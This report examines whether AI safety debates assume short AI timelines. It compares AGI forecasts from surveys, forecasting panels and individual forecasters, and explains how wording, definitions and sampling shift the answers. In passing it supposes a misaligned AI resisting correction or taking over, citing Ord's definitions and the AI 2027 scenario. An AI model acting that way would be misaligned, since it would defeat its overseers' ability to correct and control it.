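# Short AI timelines as a shared premise of AI safety debates

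## What is an AI timeline, and what would it mean for a debate to take a short one for granted?

An AI timeline is a person's or group's expectation of when artificial intelligence of some stated level will exist. The date matters to people who study the dangers of advanced AI because it affects which problems they work on, whether a five-year training programme is worth starting, and how hard they press governments this year. Many of them expect AI that changes civilisation within one or two decades, or plan as though they did. Machine learning researchers have tended to give later dates in surveys. It is hard to tell whether people in safety debates now treat the earlier expectation as settled, partly because they use the same few words for very different numbers of years and very different machines.

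AI alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the core challenge "steerability" in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, and separates the question of whether anyone can steer such a system at all from the question of where to steer it. AI safety is the wider field, which includes alignment, tests for dangerous abilities, ways of containing systems that nobody trusts, and the laws and institutions usually called AI governance. Here, a safety researcher is someone who works mainly on one of these problems, whether in a company, a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. A count of what safety researchers believe should exclude funders, forecasters and essayists, although they also take part in the debates and sometimes have more influence than the researchers.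 It should also exclude most machine learning researchers, because they work on something else.

### Which AI?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work humans do, but this definition is loose. A forecast discussed in 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in the AI safety world, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027. The same forecaster treats AI actually doing half of those jobs as a separate event, which in his central scenario comes within ten years of AGI. So even a precise definition of what AI can do doesn't settle when the effects would show up in employment figures.

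Toner prefers to avoid the term "AGI" because experts use it so differently that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies. She likes "human-level AI" better because it sounds vague, which prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" The philosopher Toby Ord partly disagrees. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, *Broad Timelines*, he defends AGI as a useful idea with imprecise boundaries, though one that becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. He concedes that the idea is already getting hard to use, since a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing frontier systems qualify. Ord would set the bar higher but accepts that this is debatable.

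For planning, Ord prefers to track transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to bring dramatic changes to civilisation. He offers three rough markers, any of which is enough: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and transformative AI will probably disrupt any that have not.

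High-level machine intelligence is narrower and much more demanding. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, use the term in their surveys of researchers who present at the top machine learning conferences. They ask when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Every task includes bricklaying and nursing. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, three well-known AI forecasters, answered a less demanding question about the year in which AI could take over 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Machines that met the AI Impacts standard could take over those jobs too, but a system that handled nearly all desk work might be useless on a building site. A consistent person must therefore give high-level machine intelligence the same year or a later one, so part of the gap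 between two groups who answered the two different questions may not be disagreement.

Most of the forecasts below come from Ord's essay. No two of them describe the same event.

| Forecaster | Stated | Level of AI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | January 2025 | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | 2025 | Learns on the job as well as a human does, in any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
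| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | About 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | At least equal to top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |

### Why a single year misleads

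A timeline is a spread of probabilities over the years in which an event might happen. For AI, the spread is usually lopsided, with a peak fairly soon and a long tail of later dates. The best single number for summarizing it is the median year, by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, but it leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

Kokotajlo is a good example because he publishes his whole distribution. He is a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. He is about as closely associated with early dates as anyone. Ord reports that his distribution in early 2026 peaked in 2028, yet he put only 27% on the AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability,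 ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord splits the same distribution by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that covered only that term would still have a 65% chance of being wrong about when the AI arrives.

Journalists have already tripped over this. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the people behind *AI 2027* had pushed back their forecast; the *Guardian* wrote of a leading expert who "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecasters answered in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Reporters, they wrote, had compared an old mode (the single likeliest year) with a new median. Some had also taken the figures on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, when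 the default display used the settings of his colleague Eli Lifland. The group admitted that it had not made its old medians or its new mode easy to find. With a lopsided distribution the mode comes well before the median, so a comparison of this kind produces a delay out of nothing. Anyone who set Kokotajlo's 2028 peak beside his 2030 median would find a two-year slip in a forecast that had not moved. (His dates had in fact lengthened a little since 2023, which made the mistake easier to believe.)

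Stating a timeline as a single year also hides agreement. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another may reply that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both statements can be true on the same probability distribution, even though people will sort the speakers into rival camps. Ord says both are true on his. His median is 2038, he puts about a one-in-five chance on the next five years, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution, though he doesn't measure how much.

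### How "short" and "long" moved

Helen Toner's essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short", published on 1 April 2025, describes how expectations have changed. Before ChatGPT, Toner recalls, people with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within our lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. People with long timelines replied that nothing pointed to such systems in, say, the next thirty years, and that attention belonged on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. By 2025, Amodei was saying that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030. As Ord summarises Toner, many staunch proponents of long timelines now say ten or twenty years, which used to count as a short timeline.

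The probability implied by "short timelines" has changed along with the years. Toner's example of the older argument is a 2016 post that argued, over 8,500 words, for a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. The post treated early arrival as a possibility worth taking seriously, a view someone could hold with a median estimate of 2070. Today, people said to have short timelines are often those who think early arrival is more likely than not. Comparing the "short timelines" of 2016 with those of 2026 therefore means comparing a tail with a median, which understates how far opinion has moved.

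In the rest of this report, a short timeline is one whose median falls within twenty years of the date of the forecast. A very short timeline has a median within five years, and a long timeline has a median more than twenty years away. These definitions stay close to older usage, which makes it easier to see how opinion has moved, but they have some odd results. Kokotajlo's 2030, stated in 2026, is very short, and so is Amodei's forecast. Ord's 2038 is short, although he argues against joining either camp. Erdil's 2045, which Ord gives as a good example of a long timeline, was twenty years away by Ord's count, so it only just counts as short here. The disagreement between 2030 and 2045 matters for many decisions, but both forecasts would once have belonged to the same camp.

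### Three ways to share a premise

The short-timelines premise is the assumption that transformative AI is likely within twenty years, or likely enough to plan around. A researcher who begins a sentence with "given short timelines" may be reporting a belief, supplying a step that the argument needs, or explaining a choice of work. A researcher can easily do one of these without the others, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

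Showing that most safety researchers believe the premise would take a survey that asks a defined group for probabilities over years, specifies the level of AI, and reaches people who never write about the subject online. Essays and podcasts aren't enough, because people who expect the world to change soon have more reason to make them. The choice of group also matters. One reader of Toner's essay on the forum wanted her to add that long timelines had become short "within people the author knows about in tech circles". The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether an AI could soon replace them, and they laughed and said it would not happen in their lifetimes. This is one anecdote, and the reader gave two possible explanations for it, that the physicists may not have known the latest systems well, or that people in tech don't know the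 latest physics and underestimate the job.

Even a good poll would not explain why people agree. They may have weighed the same evidence and reached the same answer. Their agreement may also be a selection effect, caused by who joins the group or ends up in the sample rather than by what members learn there. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to make a career of AI safety. Or the agreement may come from deference, where people adopt a view because someone they trust holds it rather than because they have worked it out themselves. If forty researchers report a median of 2032 and thirty of them took it from the same two forecasters, the poll contains far fewer than forty independent judgements. To tell these explanations apart, we would want to know what people believed before they entered the field, whose forecasts they rely on, and whether those who left or never joined think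 differently.

An argument can also depend on short timelines regardless of what its audience believes. According to Toner, the old case for early preparation was that extremely advanced AI might arrive within ten or twenty years, and that safety research, international agreement and better security at AI companies could take years or decades to build, so work should start right away. Opponents disputed the first step, and Toner thinks the resulting debate made perfect sense because both sides could see what was at issue. Substituting a later date shows how much an argument depends on the timeline. If AI arrives in 2100, the case for starting right away is much weaker, unless the preparations themselves would take most of a century. But a later date doesn't affect the claim that a capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction. Determining which arguments depend on short timelines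 requires reading them and asking the people who make them what they would conclude if they came to expect AI fifty years later, rather than relying on a survey.

People can also plan around a short timeline without expecting one, just as a householder buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. A researcher with a median of 2045 might spend all her time on work that produces results by 2030, because she thinks an early arrival would be the most dangerous kind or because her work has more leverage there. Leverage is how much a unit of work done now changes the outcome, given that AI arrives at a particular time. Ord reads much of the talk about short timelines this way: the speakers don't necessarily think the world will change in a few years, only that the chance is decent and the stakes enormous. The evidence for shared planning is in grants, hiring and abandoned projects, but it is hard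 to interpret without the planners' own probabilities. Ord's impression is that the people already working on the AI transition hedge strongly against early arrival and may have gone past hedging into betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can easily see the whole range of work. Individual decisions can be just as ambiguous. If a funder with a median of 2040 turns down every project that needs eight years, she may be seeking leverage in the early scenarios, or she may have stopped believing her 2040 estimate.

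## When do safety researchers, machine learning researchers and forecasters expect AGI?

The clearest recent record of what leading people in AI safety expect comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people working on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before the meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which they saw a 50% chance that AGI would exist. The median was 2033 among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers.

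AGI here meant an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counted as automatable once somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if no employer had adopted them. Several respondents noted that this includes much manual work. One said the estimate would be one to three years earlier if the question covered only computer jobs, because robots would be the slow part.

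Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Of the 59 people who answered, 43 (73%) gave 2035 or earlier, and 13 gave 2030 or earlier. The answers ranged from 2027 to 2045, so all of them were short timelines if "short" means within twenty years. Forty-eight people also gave the year by which they saw a 25% chance of AGI, and the median was 2030. People with earlier dates tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment and to want more money spent on addressing misaligned AI, but the link between dates and risk was weak (a correlation of −0.25).

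The range from 2031 to 2036 measures how much the 59 attendees' best guesses differed, not how sure each attendee was. A summit attendee could answer "2033" and still think there was a decent chance that AGI wouldn't arrive until 2060. Individual forecasters who publish full probability distributions give much wider ranges for their own uncertainty. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, ran from 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165.

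### The argument over who attended

Readers discussing the results online quickly objected to the sample. One wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for people who share the outlook of the effective altruism movement, the Constellation research centre in Berkeley and the Trajan House offices in Oxford. He guessed that these people do perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He saw an echo chamber in which organisers invite people who already partly agree, give them memos by central figures in the group, poll them, and then announce that the leaders of the field agree.

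The organiser who replied accepted that the event leaned towards people focused on existential risk, as intended. He disputed the point about memos, writing that attendees' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent and that many attendees had probably filled in the survey before reading any. His impression from the exercise was that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

The complaint about memos seems weak on timelines, because the memos argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, and nobody in the exchange claimed that they argued for an early AGI date. The complaint about invitations is more serious. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders, and that many who worry about present-day harms call themselves AI ethicists and would not attend a summit on existential security.

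It is less clear whether a broader guest list would have made the median earlier or later. Another critic listed five groups that the summit's dominant outlook doesn't describe well: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, researchers who study the social and multi-agent side of safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. More academics would probably have made the median later, while more people from Anthropic, whose chief executive has given some of the earliest dates for AGI, might have made it earlier. The survey is therefore a decent measure of opinion in one influential network, but it isn't a reliable measure of opinion among everyone who works on AI safety.

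### What machine learning researchers answer

The AI Impacts survey series, which Katja Grace's group has run four times, is the largest record of opinion among machine learning researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' notice of the latest round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The 1,580 researchers in the latest round answered in December 2024, but the results did not appear until September 2026.

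The median year for high-level machine intelligence, the standard that covers every task, was 2061 in the first survey and 2059 in the second. It then dropped to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and the median dropped most between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. An 18-year wait is a short timeline, which now puts the typical machine learning researcher in the same broad camp as the typical summit attendee, though their estimates are nine years apart.

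Grace's team also asks when machines could do every occupation, and gets very different answers. In 2024 the median answer was 2098.

The team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, but only about 10% replied. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. Portfolio reports the team's warning that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at these venues. The sample may also be biased in the other direction, since *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent those who are optimistic about what their field can do.

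Surveys that reach mostly academics probably lean towards their views, which seem to differ from those of company researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some at universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that automated research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how large that difference is.

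A newer and much smaller poll gives far earlier dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and another 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent is therefore in the three-to-five-year group, or roughly 2029 to 2031. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its training. Since 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18% of the sample must have said both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or no more than five years away. They may expect the breakthrough soon,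 or some may have answered without checking that their answers were consistent.

### What forecasters answer, and how to read "2050"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, regularly polls its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The institute asked about AGI from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

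*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They then gave the year in which they expected this agreement, if it happened.

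The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People quote the 2050 as though the panel thought AGI as likely as not by then. It doesn't. The year is conditional on AGI arriving this century at all, and the median expert left a 20% chance that it won't. To get the plain probability by 2050, multiply:

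chance by 2050 = chance before 2100 × chance by 2050 if it comes before 2100 = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies between 2050 and 2065. It falls where the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80), and a straight line between the two published points puts that at about 2057. The summit attendees gave unconditional years, so it is fairer to compare their 2033 with about 2057 than with the headline figure of 2050.

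Multiplying the two medians gives only an approximate answer, because they may come from different people. Suppose Ana puts 95% on AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, 30% on its coming by 2050. Ben says 80% and 80%, and Chloe says 50% and 50%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 64% and 25%, with a median of 28.5%. The shortcut is exact when everyone ranks in the same order on both questions, so that the people surest of AGI also expect it soonest. That pattern seems plausible on a real panel, and 40% is probably not far off, but only the individual answers could confirm it.

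Forecasting what a panel will say about AGI also differs from forecasting AGI itself. AGI might exist for some years before half of a large group of experts agreed that it did, and the October poll shows how far apart researchers can be on whether it exists now. In the online discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a critic pointed out that the institute's report had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities of events. The institute corrected the wording. Its report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say, by 2030, that the state of AI most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress.

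The panel's answers on AI's impact look less conservative than its AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how AI would rank by 2040 among technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% that it would be a "technology of the epoch", comparable to the rise of humans. Together, that is a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040, while the sum above gives only 20% for agreed AGI by 2039. Averages and medians don't compare exactly, but it looks as though many panelists expect enormous changes from systems that would still fail some part of the AGI definition. For planning around transformative AI, the 35% matters at least as much as the 2050 date.

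Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus expect AGI much earlier. In July 2026, their median date was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). Critics have complained that a system that is clearly not a general intelligence could meet every condition for "weakly general AI". The 2032 figure is more useful and is within a year of the summit median, but it comes from self-selected volunteers, many of whom presumably read the same blogs as the summit attendees.

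Among individuals, Kokotajlo's median stood at 2030 in early 2026. The AI Futures Project, where he works, appears to have moved earlier since. The references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) include the project's November 2026 update, according to whose title the intelligence explosion will probably "Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, is a different event from AGI, and the title doesn't give a median, but it does point to an earlier date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts fifteen forecasts of when AI will automate most cognitive work, among them Kokotajlo's, Amodei's, Ege Erdil's and the Metaculus median, on a scale that runs only to 2046. FutureSearch built the chart from researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts, and people who expect nothing dramatic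 before 2080 rarely publish such forecasts.

| Group | Sample size | Date of answers | What counts as arrival | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security attendees | 59 | February 2026 | AI can fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 2,778 in the whole survey | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
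| AI Impacts, occupations | 774 | October 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | 1,580 in the whole survey | December 2024 | As for tasks in 2023 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | 1,580 in the whole survey | December 2024 | As for occupations in 2023 | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | At least 264, counting superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
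| LEAP superforecasters | Included in the 264 | April–May 2026 | As for LEAP experts | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus forecasters | About 1,900 | July 2026 | "First general AI system", by a fixed list of conditions | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 1 | Early 2026 | AI at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| AI paper authors polled by Cybernews | 103 | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained human | Three to five years away |

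### How the wording moves the answer

The strangest result in the table is the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations in the same 2023 survey, a gap of 69 years. By December 2024 the gap was still 56 years.

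*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants were asked about tasks and 774 others about occupations, so the gap between the answers doesn't require anyone to have contradicted himself. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had just estimated dates for several particular jobs. Thinking about when a machine could replace a surgeon, for example, may have made them less likely to answer "twenty years" for all human work. Grace's team doesn't claim to know the reason for the gap.

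A second effect of wording, which moved the median by about two decades, matters more for the comparison with the summit. The AI Impacts team asks half its respondents for a year ("by when is it 50% likely?") and the other half for a probability ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). Both sets of answers should trace the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compared the raw 2023 answers. For high-level machine intelligence, people asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, or about 2043. People asked for a probability gave only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years, or about 2063.

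The published date of 2047 combines answers to both kinds of question. The summit organisers asked only for a year, which produces earlier dates. When asked the same way, the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an answer of about 2043, so the apparent gap shrinks by four years even before accounting for definitions.

Adamczewski also proposed a new headline figure that pools the answers about tasks and occupations, giving the two equal weight. For each year he took the median probability across respondents, where Grace's team had taken the average. He also replaced the team's fitted curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each person's answers, which made little difference. The result gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He proposed the new figure partly because people had been quoting the survey selectively. Among 20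 articles citing the 2023 results, he found seven that gave a date for full automation. Six of those reported only the figure for tasks, and one reported both.

The reanalysis is a useful corrective to "researchers say 2047", but its middle estimate of 2073 deserves little weight. It is a compromise between two sets of answers that can't both be right. Adamczewski has very low confidence that taking the median of people's probabilities is better than averaging them, and he chose the median mainly for convenience. On the occupations question, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near 0% for 2080 and 2100 and another gave probabilities near 100%, so a figure in the middle describes almost nobody's view. He advises quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 and the disagreement behind it. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

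These results don't show how machine learning researchers would answer the summit's question. The summit organisers' explanation of an automatable job closely follows the AI Impacts wording for occupations, which produced a forecast of 2098. But the organisers asked about 90% of roles, while Grace's team asks about all of them. The last tenth could take a very long time if it includes priests, nursery teachers and some kinds of plumber. (Grace's team tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, but respondents may not manage to.) One reader of the summit results thought the change from "all" to "90%" explained most of why the attendees' answers clustered so tightly. Another thought the main reason was that the surveys reached different people. Asking a few hundred conference authors the 90% question would do much to settle the disagreement.

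### Whose forecasts have done better?

Almost none of the dates predicted for AGI have arrived, so the available evidence on forecasting accuracy comes from smaller predictions, mostly of scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Those predictions have mostly been too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that experts in 2021 badly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. When the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a follow-up contest for 2023, forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts did even worse.

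The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise concludes that the median expert on its panel "is substantially underestimating the progress" of the best AI systems. The institute asked how accurate those systems would be, by set dates, on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, years ahead of the forecast. The institute adds that the problems change over time and later scores could be lower, but the question will still resolve at 33% or more.

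In the spring 2026 round, AI progress again came close to exceeding the forecasts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the highest estimate for any model was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase expected by the end of the year had appeared in under three weeks, though the model must have existed for some time before METR published. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings beyond the May result, but the same experts gave 2030 as their median for reaching it, and superforecasters gave 2028.

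There is a fair case for shifting the LEAP median earlier, and the panelists have begun to do so. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts raised their average expectation of AI's impact by 0.20 points on the ten-level scale, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. The superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts for both eight-hour tasks and AGI, which is mild evidence against the view that early dates reflect an enthusiasm found only among AI insiders.

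It is much harder to say how far to shift. A benchmark is a set of well-defined problems with known answers, and a system can quickly master it while still being unable to run a payroll department. People who underestimated how fast test scores would rise may also be underestimating how soon AGI will arrive, or they may have been right that scores would come to mean less. The experts' poor record also doesn't show that the summit attendees forecast well, and the attendees have no published track record as a group. Kokotajlo's dates moved slightly later between 2023 and early 2026, before the November update appeared to bring them forward again. The evidence supports the claim that typical experts expect too little progress over the next year or two, but it is much less useful for judging whether 2033 is a better guess than 2045.

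### How much of the gap is real

The summit's figure of 2033 is nine years earlier than the AI Impacts figure of 2042 for tasks. Some of that gap comes from the survey dates. The AI Impacts researchers answered in December 2024, fourteen months before the summit attendees, and their median had moved five years earlier in the preceding fourteen months. At that pace, it would have reached about 2037 by February 2026, or about 2039 at the slower pace of the whole series since 2016. The question format explains more of the gap, since the summit organisers asked for a year. AI Impacts' "every task" is also a harder standard than the summit's 90% of roles. Together, these differences could plausibly account for all nine years.

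On the occupations figure, the gap between machine learning researchers and the summit attendees would still be nearly half a century even if the 2098 date had fallen by another eighteen years, as it did between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The two groups differ by almost nothing or by two generations, depending on which of two nearly equivalent questions one relies on. The AI Impacts surveys are good evidence that researchers' dates are getting earlier, but they don't reliably show how far apart the two groups now are.

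LEAP offers a better comparison, because its members answered within three months of the summit and also had to name a year, so the main remaining differences are the definition and the sample. The raw gap is 17 years, or about 24 after converting the panel's median to an unconditional one. The panel's definition is stricter in that it covers every non-physical occupation and requires a majority of experts to agree. It is easier in that it leaves out physical work, which the summit respondent quoted earlier thought would add one to three years. The stricter requirements might account for several years of the gap, perhaps ten, but 24 would be surprising. A reasonable guess is that the views of the summit attendees and the LEAP experts really differ by about a decade.

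*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Academics averaged 3.18, industry researchers and engineers 2.93, and safety researchers 1.86. Safety researchers were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 against 2.40 for academics. Differing definitions can't explain these gaps, because everyone was given the same definition of AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The statement about AGI being too far away also mixes a date with an attitude, since someone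 who expects AGI in 2070 may still think it worth worrying about.

The summit attendees and machine learning researchers differ in the spread of their answers as well as in their medians, and the difference in spread is harder to explain away. None of the 59 summit attendees gave a year after 2045. In the raw 2023 answers that Adamczewski tabulated, about 15% of the machine learning researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence chose 2073 or later, at least 50 years away. Another 15% chose 2030 or earlier, which is sooner than most of the summit attendees expected.

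## How did expectations inside the field become so short?

Toner's example of the older argument for early preparation is a 2016 Open Philanthropy post by Holden Karnofsky. The foundation has roots in the effective altruism movement and became the largest funder of AI safety work. Karnofsky put the chance of advanced AI by 2036 at more than 10%. He wrote that without that forecast, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's focus areas, but he would not have ranked it so highly.

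Karnofsky drew on a small circle of technical advisers. He wrote in a post that he had spoken most with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, all close friends. He warned that they were early in their careers and didn't represent AI researchers in general. He also suggested that a few broadly applicable methods might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks, which has aged well. Readers quoted these passages in December 2025 while arguing over Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

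### From brain computation to a date

Four years later Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace this kind of judgement with a model. Her 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Her best guess for the median date was about 2050.

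The model starts from the human brain, which may do about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, give or take a factor of a hundred. Cotra assumed that a machine of similar ability would need about ten times as many. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a machine with the methods of 2020, so she estimated it from six starting points, or anchors.

| Anchor | What it takes as a guide | Median training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
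|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes between birth and adulthood | 10²⁸ |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10³¹ |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after years | 10³⁸ |
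| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra turned an estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI into a year by assuming that better methods would keep reducing the amount needed, that computation would keep getting cheaper, and that companies would keep spending more. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when somebody can afford the training run.

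In a simplified version of the calculation, training needs 10³³ FLOP. At the 2020 price of about a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, that would cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than anyone has. Suppose the FLOP needed and the price per FLOP each halve every two and a half years. By 2040 each has halved eight times, so the cost has fallen by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to be $1 billion in 2025 and to double every two years after that. It would reach about $180 billion in 2040, having passed the cost of training shortly before.

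If training needs a thousand times more computation, the projected date moves back by less than eight years at these rates, because the cost of computation falls while the budget rises. Estimates of computation that differ by a factor of ten trillion can therefore still produce a usable range of dates, although Cotra's caps on spending and on the gains from better methods lengthen the delay for the largest anchors. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's aggressive assumptions gave a median of 2040 and a 45% chance by 2036, while her conservative ones gave a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036. Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036.

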